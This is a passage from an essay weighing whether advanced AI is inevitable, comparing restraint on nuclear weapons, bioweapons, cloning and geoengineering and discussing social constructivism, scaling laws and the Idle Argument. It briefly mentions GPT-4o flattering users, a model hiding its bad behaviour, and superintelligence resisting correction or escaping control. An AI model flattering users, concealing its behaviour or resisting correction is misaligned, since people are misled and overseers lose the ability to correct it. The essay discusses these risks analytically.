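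Korzekwa also gives the best reason to discount the nuclear case. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is better public health, which power companies can't charge for, so they had less incentive to build plants than the total benefit suggests. An AI company that automates a job can charge the employer for it. For this reason, and because coal and gas are available, nuclear power is much easier to refuse than AI, as Barnett and colleagues say.

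### Making a substitute

But people can create substitutes. Drago points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, so people set out to make one. Governments subsidised wind and solar power before either could compete, and the resulting sales lowered their costs along the same kind of curve that nuclear power had left.

This is an example of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective or preferred technologies relative to dangerous ones. It gives companies a reason to leave the dangerous technology without requiring anyone to ban it. Drago says renewables now supply close to half of all electricity, but that looks like their share of generating capacity, since they produced closer to a third of electricity in 2024. Renewables now compete on price, which the fossil fuel industry's experts had said would never happen.

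The shift away from fossil fuels has been slow. They still supply most of the world's energy, and the carbon dioxide released during the decades of delay remains in the air. Drago acknowledges that the long gap between industrialisation and catastrophic climate change gave people time they may not have with AI.

Another difficulty is that a solar farm and a coal plant both sell electricity, so a household that switches loses nothing if the supply is reliable. An employer who buys AI that assists staff still has to pay the staff. That AI can fully substitute for AI that replaces them only if people working with it do better or cheaper work than the machine alone. Subsidies could narrow a price gap, as they did for solar power, but they would have to last as long as the gap did.

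Drago's other example is the Moon landing, for which the US government paid engineers to develop technology that had no market demand. It shows that a state can bring a technology forward by decades. Holding one back is harder because it requires cooperation from others, which the Moon landing did not.

### Cloning, edited babies and the climate

Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later no country is known to have cloned a person. Grace finds this restraint notable because countries did not explicitly coordinate it, even though cloning and genetic modification might have made them more competitive. Restraint on heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that children will pass on, has been less complete. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Nobody has a good estimate of how much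 benefit this restraint has prevented. Some families with hereditary diseases go without a possible remedy, though many can screen embryos instead.

Barnett and colleagues are right, though, that cloning is slow to produce benefits. A government that cloned its best physicists today would wait about 25 years for the first clones to start work, and few governments plan that far ahead. Cloning therefore shows that rival states can hold to a shared sense of what is unacceptable when the benefit is distant, but not whether they would still do so if they expected the benefit next year.

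Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, is a better test of whether people will turn down something very valuable. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could bring worldwide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Large countries could each gain at least tens of billions. None has tried it, because nobody has done the research that would show whether the risks are small. Climate scientists and environmental groups have opposed that research. However, most of the gain would come in the future, and any country that paid would share the benefit with all its rivals.

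The episode also shows how much influence a few scientists can have. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on using particles to limit warming. Within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold. A taboo is not very secure if one respected person can break it, and Korzekwa doubts that scientists could establish a taboo for AI now that so many of them have built careers on it.

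In the 1970s, biologists took the more modest step of pausing early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on guidelines that prohibited certain experiments but let most of the work go ahead. The pause and the guidelines slowed genetic engineering somewhat but did not prevent its development.

### The ban that the Soviet Union broke

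Biological weapons show how a ban can fail while appearing to succeed. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Korzekwa cites the Soviet programme as the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical.

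Grace wonders whether biological weapons are not very useful, in which case countries lose little by giving them up. That fits the American decision, since the United States could rely on nuclear weapons instead. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and built biological ones anyway, so having a substitute was not enough to produce restraint. The convention had no inspectors, so Soviet leaders could reasonably expect to get away with violating it, and they did for about two decades.

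Such a ban may still be worth having. It makes open programmes harder to justify and keeps foreign scientists from openly helping states that cheat. But it puts the states that comply at a disadvantage they don't know about, which is particularly dangerous if the forbidden technology is decisive.

### Nuclear weapons as the true test

The start of the nuclear age supports Barnett and colleagues. Wellerstein recounts in *Nuclear Proliferation* that American officials launched their programme out of fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944 they knew that the German effort was insubstantial, but they were now worried about a Soviet bomb. They tried to buy up the rights to all the world's significant uranium deposits, but the Soviet Union still tested a weapon in 1949.

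The limited spread of nuclear weapons since then is harder for determinists to explain. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, describes it in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey, generalising from three countries, wrote that no country had yet resisted the temptation to build the bomb once it was physically able to. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and after India's test in 1974 the CIA named ten more that had the potential and the incentives to follow. Since that test, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired them. Nine countries have the bomb today, and about two dozen others keep some of the means to build one as a hedge.

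*When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. About two-thirds of the countries that considered the bomb therefore never got it, but 10 of the 17 that launched a programme (59%) did. Most of the countries that held back did so before launching a programme, a stage that the leading AI developers passed long ago. The figures do not prove that launching a programme makes it harder to stop, because the countries that launched one were presumably the keenest.

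Robichaud gives four reasons why so few countries built the bomb: promises of protection from the superpowers, controls on nuclear exports, the threat of sanctions or attack, and a norm that made the weapons disreputable. The first gives Barnett and colleagues a good reply, because a country under American protection had America's bomb as a substitute for its own.

In 1963 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, listed eight countries that might acquire the bomb within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, and none of them could depend on a superpower's protection. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden did not, and all of these except Sweden were American allies. Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that countries were more willing to forgo even the most powerful weapon ever made when they had a substitute, such as an ally's protection.

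This saves the theory but undermines its conclusion. Diplomats negotiated the substitute, and governments paid for it. The bomb's advantage also depended on what the neighbours had. The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed, let each of them forgo nuclear weapons with some assurance that the others would too. If people can create substitutes and reduce the advantage, they can do a good deal to make restraint possible, even if it works only under those conditions.

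Some countries have even given up nuclear weapons they already had. South Africa built six nuclear warheads and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in exchange for economic and security assistance. These cases contradict a manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement in favour of unrestrained technical progress, which Garrison Lovely quotes in Obsolete: "The ratchet of progress only ever turns in one direction." Russia later invaded Ukraine, which suggests how dangerous this kind of restraint can be.

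Restraint also depended on force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. NTI's *Three Strikes* recounts more recent strikes by the United States and Israel on Iran, which was not complying with its obligations to inspectors. The countries that already had the bomb did not give it up. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 warheads aimed at each other.

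The system is now weakening. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports 12,187 warheads and predicts that the long decline in their number will reverse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In May, for the third conference in a row, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document.

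Barnett and colleagues are right that humanity did not forgo nuclear weapons, but wrong to treat this as proof that restraint failed, since only nine countries have them. Whether similar restraint would be enough for AI depends on where the danger comes from. Limiting advanced AI to nine countries or companies would be a great achievement if the danger grows with the number that have it, but useless if the first system to escape control could cause a global catastrophe.

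### Where AI fits

The ratings below are rough judgements. The fossil fuels row covers fossil fuels rather than the renewables displacing them, because fossil fuels are the technology people had reason to resist.

| Technology | Military or economic advantage | Substitutes | Ease of verification | Capable actors | Visibility of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Some: an ally's weapons | Moderate: fuel plants are conspicuous, but Iraq hid a programme | Dozens of states | Very high since 1945 |
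| Nuclear power | Moderate | Many | High | Dozens of states | High after accidents |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Other weapons | Low | Many states | Moderate: the cause of an outbreak can be hidden |
| Cloning and heritable gene editing | Low for decades | Some: embryo screening | Low to moderate | Many laboratories | Moderate |
| Fossil fuels | Very high | Poor at first, now good | High | Almost every country | Low at first, then rising |
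| Advanced AI | Very high | Unclear | Moderate for large data centres, low for what runs in them | A few leaders, tens of others | Low for the worst harms, which are still forecasts |

Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison to AI in the size of the advantage they offer and in the fear of what a rival will do with them. People might also control the two in somewhat similar ways. Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the most advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something they can control, much as enriched uranium does.

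Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think AI resembles nuclear technology too weakly to base policy on the comparison. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, better algorithms can make up for missing hardware, and a trained model is software that people can copy indefinitely. AI development also spans tens of firms and countries, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out. Even where the hardware is easy to find, an inspector may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine, as Korzekwa observes. In that respect AI is more like biological weapons, where the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon.

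Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This could make a race less desperate, because a country slightly behind is not defenceless, but it also means there is no obvious threshold for a treaty to set. They acknowledge that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead.

Unlike nearly all the weapons in Maas's collection, AI earns money while it is being developed. Many of the projects that governments dropped needed years of work with an uncertain result and had nothing to sell in the meantime, so governments could cancel them without taking income away from anyone. AI companies sell each version and can put the revenue towards the next. In this respect, AI is more like fossil fuels, which were profitable at every stage and which people have displaced only by offering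 buyers an alternative.

Restraint would also have to work better for AI than it did in most of these cases. As Korzekwa notes, the risks of past technologies mostly grew with how much people built, so a rule that stopped half the reactors removed about half the risk. He Jiankui's experiment endangered a few children, and the general refusal to edit embryos continued afterward. If a single AI system could threaten everyone, restraint might have to prevent every violation.

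The rules would also have to come sooner. In 2023, Robichaud compared AI to nuclear science in the 1930s, when physicists could see that harm was possible but nobody had seen a nuclear explosion. After Hiroshima, governments took about three decades to turn a weak non-proliferation system into a strong one. Cloning and geoengineering show that people can refuse a technology before any disaster, but neither was a product that millions of people were already using.

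## What do social constructivists say is still open to choice in AI?

People who accept a technology can still choose what form it takes, and social constructivists study how they have done so. Their method suggests that much of what people call AGI, such as its autonomy or its purpose of replacing workers, reflects the goals of particular groups rather than a law of nature. This view is largely right about how AI came to be what it is, but it is a weaker guide to what anyone can still change.

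### How the bicycle got its shape

The classic constructivist study, Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), is about the bicycle. Its method comes from the sociology of science, where David Bloor had asked his colleagues to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, under Bloor's rule, a sociologist can't explain some physicists' past belief in N-rays, which do not exist, by bias and then explain the belief in X-rays simply by its truth. Pinch and Bijker applied the rule to machines, so a historian can't just say that a design succeeded because it worked, but must also ask who decided what counted as working.

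Constructivists begin by identifying the relevant social groups, each made up of people who see a technology in the same way. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. These groups disagreed about what the bicycle was, which constructivists call interpretive flexibility. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* recounts that young men saw a "macho machine", while women and older men saw a dangerous one. The disagreement affected design because each group had a different problem to solve. Racers wanted a larger front wheel, which went further with each turn of the pedals, and nervous riders wanted a smaller one.

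The process ends in closure, when the groups stop seeing a problem and one design comes to seem the only one. *The Social Construction of Technology* describes rhetorical closure, in which somebody declares the problem solved, as bicycle makers did when they advertised safety. Closure can also come when a design turns out to solve a different problem. According to the University of Missouri–St. Louis' *The Social Construction*, Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration, and few people liked the look of the tyre, but it was faster, so the sporting cyclists came to want it. By 1898, after about nineteen years of experiments, people took for granted that a bicycle was a low machine with a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond frame and air tyres.

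One could object that this design won because it was better. Bijker later wrote that machines work because relevant groups have accepted them, which sounds as if acceptance were enough. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in the *Introductory essay* to their collection on the social shaping of technology, think this underplays the material world. They are right, since a square wheel would not roll however many people accepted it. But which design is better still depends on who is judging, and the high-wheeler was better for young men who wanted to show off.

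### What somebody chose about AI

AI has relevant social groups too. A developer may see a language model as a step towards AGI, while an employer sees the same model as a way to cut payroll, a translator as a competitor and a teacher as a way for students to cheat. At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman suggested that the AGI era had begun but offered no test for whether it had. He came close to rhetorical closure, in which a debate ends because people are persuaded that the question is settled.

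Training on human feedback has a history something like the air tyre's. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, developed it as a way to make AI systems do what people want. Companies with little interest in that problem then adopted it because it made chatbots pleasant to use.

Critics of the industry argue that people chose at least five properties of advanced AI:

- **Generality.** Developers can build one system for nearly every task or many systems for particular tasks.
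- **Autonomy.** A system can act alone for long periods or wait for a person at each step.
- **Effect on workers.** Companies can design AI to replace employees or to make them more capable.
- **Control.** A few companies can hold the systems, or many people can run and alter them.
- **What counts as intelligence.** Researchers decide which abilities to test, and so what developers aim for.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, focus on the last of these. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that evaluates as well as describes. Definitions of AGI therefore contain judgements about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which leaves out looking after one's own children. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI company founder, proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve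 Wozniak of Apple proposed testing whether it can enter an average American home and make coffee. A machine could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also apply an old criticism of intelligence tests to AI. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a single factor, g. But the pattern does not prove that g causes the results, because other causal structures could produce the same correlations. A single score for AGI, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, has the same weakness, since it can be a convenient summary without measuring any one thing that a machine has more or less of.

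Definitions of AGI can direct effort and money, even though OpenAI could drop the word tomorrow without changing a product. OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could license, so the definition of AGI affected what Microsoft could use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people whom AI affects to help decide which forms of machine intelligence are worth pursuing. Their participation would make the decision more legitimate, but companies could still ignore it.

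Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) discuss the other four properties in *How AI Fails Us*, a paper from Harvard's ethics centre. They argue that the leading laboratories share a commitment to outperforming humans and to making machines autonomous, and that these goals lead to centralisation, because a laboratory that wants credit for a machine that is intelligent by itself will put as many resources as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. By their account, Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI in one year to develop GPT-3, with a staff of about 150. That is nearly $7 million per employee, roughly the ratio at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975.

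Social constructivists cite research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo as evidence that companies can choose between replacing and assisting workers. New technology takes some tasks away from workers and creates others for them. From 1947 to 1987, these two effects largely balanced, and workers' share of income held steady. Later, machines took over tasks faster and new tasks appeared more slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality to automation.

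These figures show that the balance has varied, as one would expect if people influence it. That doesn't establish that anyone could restore the earlier balance with today's AI, which can do many of the new tasks too. But Siddarth and colleagues point out that taxes and regulations can make machines artificially cheap compared with workers, and a legislature can change those policies.

### What became of the alternatives

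Siddarth and colleagues wrote in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, that "we are not locked into this trajectory". Their examples of another path were the personal computer, the internet, Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project, all of which help people do things together. They wanted researchers and funders to move money towards such work.

Most of the money went into increasingly general systems. The leading companies have kept building them and now sell agents that work with little supervision. Work on the alternatives continues on a much smaller scale. Glen Weyl, who co-wrote the paper, published the book *Plurality* with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, in 2024. Divya Siddarth co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say in AI.

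The paper's claim that the dominant approach is unproductive has held up poorly, at least in mathematics. Anthropic's general model Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and MoveTheNeedle.news reported that the proof had passed independent checks. The paper's warning about concentrated power has held up better, because very few companies can afford to train such a model.

Tudge and Schmitt (2026) are more hopeful in *Acting Upon Us*. They call for "technodiversity", which means deliberately developing several kinds of technology at once. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that this is possible, because it put efficiency and access ahead of scale. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run DeepSeek's models, which makes a real difference to who controls AI. But DeepSeek also says it is pursuing AGI, so it has the same goal of generality as other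 AGI developers, at lower cost.

Tudge and Schmitt also describe artists who adapted an assembly-line robot arm to play with a cat. The example shows that a machine can have uses its makers never planned. It is weaker evidence that another kind of AI could attract enough money and customers to compete, because the artists' project did not face commercial competition.

### How an expectation can come true

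If other paths were available, we need to explain why the industry took this one. Determinists can answer that technologies follow natural trajectories, with each step leading to the next. MacKenzie and Wajcman object that the trajectory itself needs explaining. The German firm I. G. Farben and its predecessors seemed to follow a natural trajectory when they went from making ammonia to wood alcohol and then to petrol from coal, each time by combining chemicals with hydrogen at high pressure. But the American firm Du Pont took the first two steps and not the third. Germany wanted to do without imported fuel in wartime, and the United States had no such need. Similarly, American and Soviet engineers both started from the German V-2 missile but ended up with significantly different missiles.

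Donald MacKenzie argues that many technologies follow the path they do because people expect them to. If engineers, investors and customers all believe that a technology will win, they give it their money and effort, and it improves while its rivals stagnate. His best example is the laser gyroscope, which uses light to measure how an aircraft turns. According to Livingstone's *Machines and Us*, a review of MacKenzie's essays, it became the standard in aircraft navigation largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy rather than inherent superiority. Boeing's wish to look modern mattered about as much as the instrument's accuracy.

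The most famous trajectory is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least a decade. Mollick (2006) shows that this was a series of different laws. Moore's first version rested on five data points and an argument about the cheapest way to make chips. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to about two years, partly because he expected a new kind of memory chip that then failed. Journalists later settled on 18 months, but nobody Mollick spoke to could trace that figure to its source. In Mollick's own data on memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the doubling time was about 26 months.

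Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number by 1,024, while doubling every 26 months multiplies it by about 25. People could keep believing in a single accurate law because they kept changing what it predicted.

The industry eventually began to plan around Moore's law. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry". Competition made the plan hard to ignore. When chipmakers were developing the 64K memory chip, most American firms tried experimental techniques that would also help with the next generation, and they ran late. Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs and got to market almost two years earlier. From then on, a firm that fell behind the expected pace lost customers, and a firm that delayed a product to leap ahead could lose them too.

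Belief alone would not have kept the trend going. Doubling chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to a finding quoted by the American think tank ITIF (2019). Companies kept to the schedule by spending more and more. Competition also explains Mollick's evidence as well as prophecy does, since Japanese firms would have taken business from slow rivals even if nobody had heard of Moore's law.

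A self-fulfilling prophecy about AGI is hard to criticise because each success looks like good forecasting. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that self-fulfilling predictions in general deflect scrutiny from whoever made them.

### Are AI's scaling laws another Moore's law?

AI companies plan by scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to the resources that go into training it. A simple version is:

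L(C) = k · C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text), k is a constant, and b measures how quickly the loss falls as computation increases. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported a value of about 0.05 for b. At that value, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation.

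A scaling law contains no dates. It predicts what a developer will get from a given amount of computation, and people's expectations don't change that result if the data and method stay the same. Moore's law, by contrast, predicts what chipmakers will achieve by a certain year, so it includes a guess about how hard they will try.

Expectations affect how much computation companies buy. A company spends billions on its next model because it expects loss to keep falling as computation increases, and investors fund the model because they expect the same. Better methods also reduce the loss reached with a given amount of computation, and a company can find more of them by hiring more researchers. The yearly pace of AI progress is therefore partly self-fulfilling, as Moore's law was, although the relation between computation and loss is not. A government could slow progress by limiting computation,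 since no law of nature fixes the pace.

Success also makes the chosen technology better than its rivals. Chips, software and engineers' skills now suit large language models, and any other approach would start years behind. MacKenzie and Wajcman, following the economist Brian Arthur, attribute this path dependence to technologies improving as people use them. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that if a rival were clearly superior, someone would profit by switching to it. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept this, but they think people seldom know which technology would be superior after equal investment. In AI, for example, nobody knows how capable specialised or assistive systems would be today if they had received as much money as large language models.

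### What nobody chose

Some of AI's properties seem to have emerged without any group choosing them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and the model could also translate and do simple arithmetic, although nobody had trained it separately for either. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that general methods that use more computation keep beating methods that build in human expertise. If building general systems is the cheapest way to get most abilities, people who want only specialised systems will have to pay more for them.

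Constructivists can accept that physics limits what people can build. MacKenzie and Wajcman chose the word "shaping" partly because "construction" might suggest that there was nothing solid about what was constructed. They cite two early nineteenth-century designers of suspension bridges. James Finley, an American, sold local builders the right to use his patent, so he chose proportions that made the calculations easy. Claude-Louis Navier, a French state engineer who wanted promotion as a scientist, designed a bridge to show what advanced mathematics could do. Physics ruled out many designs, and some bridges built to Finley's patent collapsed, but the same physics allowed two very different designs.

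By that reasoning, AI's properties are probably not all equally open. Generality looks the least open, because so much ability comes from broad training. Autonomy is more open, because the same model can answer one question at a time or run for days with access to a company's accounts, depending on the permissions people give it, though competition pushes companies to grant those permissions. Whether AI replaces workers depends on its abilities and on wages, taxes and law. Ownership is the most open in a technical sense, because the way neural networks work doesn't determine who collects the profits.

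Unwanted behaviour is a harder problem for constructivists. People disagreed about what a bicycle was for, but bicycles did not develop new behaviour that their makers then had to explain. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. No relevant group had asked for this, and OpenAI traced it partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

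MacKenzie and Wajcman never claimed that technologies turn out as anyone intends. The US military paid for smaller electronics, for instance, but the integrated circuit eventually succeeded even though the military had at first preferred a different approach. People chose GPT-4o's training signal, release and withdrawal, but they did not choose its flattery. Constructivists can therefore explain how the flattery came about.

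Social constructivists can't infer that people can change whatever they have made. Tudge and Schmitt write that "if technology is socially constructed, then it can be reconstructed", but drivers create traffic jams that no driver stuck in them can end. To remake a technology, someone has to know which change would work and be in a position to make it. OpenAI met both conditions with GPT-4o, because it had noticed that the model flattered users and it owned the model. A developer whose model hid its bad behaviour wouldn't know what to change, and most of the public isn't in a position to make changes.

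### Power and the missing groups

In a 1993 essay, Langdon Winner charged that constructivists studied how technologies arise but neglected how they affect people afterwards, and that their method overlooked groups with no voice in the process. MacKenzie and Wajcman concede the second point. Constructivists identify relevant groups from historical documents, where excluded people, often women, ethnic minorities and manual workers, may not appear. A historian who relied on AI companies' announcements would find many developers and investors, but few of the workers who label training data.

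The bicycle example also makes choice look easier than it usually is. A woman who thought the high-wheeler dangerous could refuse to buy one, which gave manufacturers a reason to build something else. A job applicant screened by AI doesn't have that influence because she is not the customer. Tudge and Schmitt say that companies are assuming compliance instead of seeking consent by building AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid.

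Powerful groups can also bring about closure. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives the example of household refrigerators. People had a choice between gas and electric refrigerators, but the electric kind prevailed largely because the electric power industry, which had a great deal to gain, influenced consumers decades earlier.

Winner thought that a technology can favour some political arrangements over others. He argued that plutonium-based nuclear power would require so much security against theft that it could erode civil liberties. MacKenzie and Wajcman note that this had not happened by 1999, but they think the general form of the argument deserves attention. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* reports that constructivists accused Winner and other philosophers of relying on determinist ideas that did not fit the evidence.

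MacKenzie and Wajcman admit that the first edition of their book dealt mainly with society's influence on technology and neglected technology's influence on society. AI's influence on society could leave fewer people with a say in how it develops. A company that profits from one generation of AI can spend the money on lobbying and on building the next generation, while workers whom AI has replaced have less bargaining power.

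### Can superintelligence be certain and still open to shaping?

People who discuss AI often assume that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, will arrive, and then say that society can shape it. This can seem inconsistent, because it combines determinism about the arrival with constructivism about everything afterwards.

It is sometimes contradictory to say that AI's arrival is inevitable but its form is open to choice. For example, someone might believe that superintelligence is certain because competition defeats anyone who holds back, and also that society can insist on close human supervision. If supervision makes AI slower or more expensive, the same competition should defeat anyone who insists on it. That person has to explain why society can resist competition to require supervision but not to prevent superintelligence.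 A law that covered every competitor might make supervision possible, but it might also be able to stop superintelligence, in which case superintelligence was never certain.

Someone can believe both that superintelligence is certain and that its effects are open to choice, provided that whatever makes it certain doesn't also settle those effects. For example, they might expect superintelligence because scaling laws keep holding and several countries can afford the computers. Neither fact determines who will own the system or how governments will tax the profits. If superintelligence arrives, then, its effects will depend on what people have decided. Doctors reason this way about ageing, which they cannot prevent but whose course they can often improve.

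A speaker who thinks superintelligence is likely but not certain does not contradict themselves either, since a person who puts the chance at 80% can try to prevent it and also prepare for it.

The conditional claim needs a time frame, however. If a superintelligence could resist correction, people could shape it only before they built it or while they still controlled it. "Society can shape superintelligence" might then be true today and false a few years later.

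## If advanced AI is coming anyway, does anyone's action still matter?

Even if AGI is certain to arrive, people's actions can still change when it comes, who controls it and how much harm it does. Philosophers recognized more than two thousand years ago that it is a mistake to conclude "nothing we do matters" from "it will happen". Their answer is still good, but it leaves the difficulty that AGI may depend on what everyone does together and hardly at all on what any one person does.

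### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero sets it out in *On Fate*, which The Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English. It is addressed to someone who is ill:

1. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to.
2. If you are fated to recover, you will do so whether or not you call a doctor.
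3. If you are fated not to recover, you will not do so whether or not you call a doctor.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero noticed that the argument works just as well without fate, as long as it has always been true or always been false that you will recover. But the same holds for any outcome, so the argument would make all action pointless. Applied to AGI, it would make building AGI as pointless as campaigning against it.

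The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate determines everything, but he still rejected steps 2 and 3. He said that some facts are simple and hold whatever anyone does, while others are fated together with something else. Even if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he can't wrestle without an opponent. Likewise, a patient may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that earlier causes could determine that a patient will recover, even though she would die without treatment.

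Cicero's example of a simple fact, one that holds whatever anyone does, is that Socrates will die on a certain day. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* calls this "quite inapt", since the day depends on what Socrates does. A better example is that he will die at some point. AGI's arrival is not a simple fact, because training a model depends on people providing chips, electricity, money and staff. Even if its arrival were as certain as Socrates's death, its date would still depend on what people do.

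Chrysippus's reply also answers a common accusation against determinists, that people who truly believed their cause inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. Drago repeats the Idle Argument when he makes this accusation against Marx, who called revolution a law of history yet wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and against Mechanize, which is recruiting engineers for a future it considers inevitable. A Marxist can answer that the revolution is bound to come through pamphlets, and Mechanize can answer that automation is bound to come through its recruits. But Mechanize's founders can't then also claim that automation will come whatever engineers decide.

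A more careful version of the argument is that automation needs some engineers but no particular ones. If one refuses, another will take the job. On this view, AGI depends on engineers as a group but is almost inevitable whatever any one of them does. Chrysippus's patient had more control, because her recovery depended on whether she herself called the doctor.

Another ancient philosopher, Carneades, objected that if earlier causes determine everything, then nothing is in our power, however effective our actions are. The Stoics answered that an action can be ours, and can work, even if we could not have done otherwise. Scholars still disagree about whether this answer fully succeeds, and *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that one later version of the Idle Argument does work against the Stoics. We can think about AGI without settling this, but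 Carneades's distinction between having an effect and having a choice is useful. A chief executive whose investors would dismiss anyone who slowed down helps to cause AGI but has little choice about it. For citizens to have agency over AGI, they need both a choice and the ability to affect what happens.

### The same destination by different routes

The Stoics reportedly compared a person to a dog tied to a cart, which can trot along or be dragged but goes where the cart goes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that the Stoic Chrysippus meant that outcomes are fixed whatever we do. But the image fits the view of Barnett and colleagues that people can only choose between hastening full automation and waiting for others to start it. Even on that view, people have good reason to care how fast automation comes and under what conditions.

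*Water Above the Ocean* uses the British Empire as an example of an inevitable outcome that came about in different ways. Britain was too small to govern a distant empire forever, so the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent eventually. The United States did so quickly, while Canada and Australia did so through a slow withdrawal of royal power. In India, independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The essay also traces America's unusually strong protection of free speech to the priorities of the 1780s.

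These countries started from very different positions, so the example is better evidence that routes vary than that anyone chose them. But people did choose some of the terms. In February 1947 the British government announced that it would leave India by June 1948. The viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, then brought the date forward to August 1947, and officials published the new border with Pakistan two days after independence. Historians disagree about whether a slower departure would have saved lives, but the date and the border mattered even though independence was coming anyway.

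Such choices can keep mattering because of path dependence. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. After 100 draws the urn will hold 102 balls, but nobody can predict how many will be red. The expected final share of red balls always equals the current share. The first draw moves that share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, a gap of 33 percentage points between the two outcomes. For the hundredth draw, the gap is only 1/102, or about one percentage point.

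Barnett and colleagues could reply that the urn for AI is biased. If every red draw added two red balls and every blue draw added only one blue ball, the share of red would approach 100% in the long run, whatever the first draws were. This may be a fair model of whether AI replaces workers, if replacement has a large enough advantage, but it is a poor model of who owns the AI, because the technology does not determine ownership. Even in the biased urn, a run of blue draws at the start can delay red's dominance for a long time.

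### How long could an early choice last?

Early choices about AI might last much longer than the terms of India's independence. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that some events this century could have predictable effects for as long as civilisation survives. In the past, rulers died, their successors had other values, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans. AGI could remove these obstacles to lasting control. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. It could then reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals.

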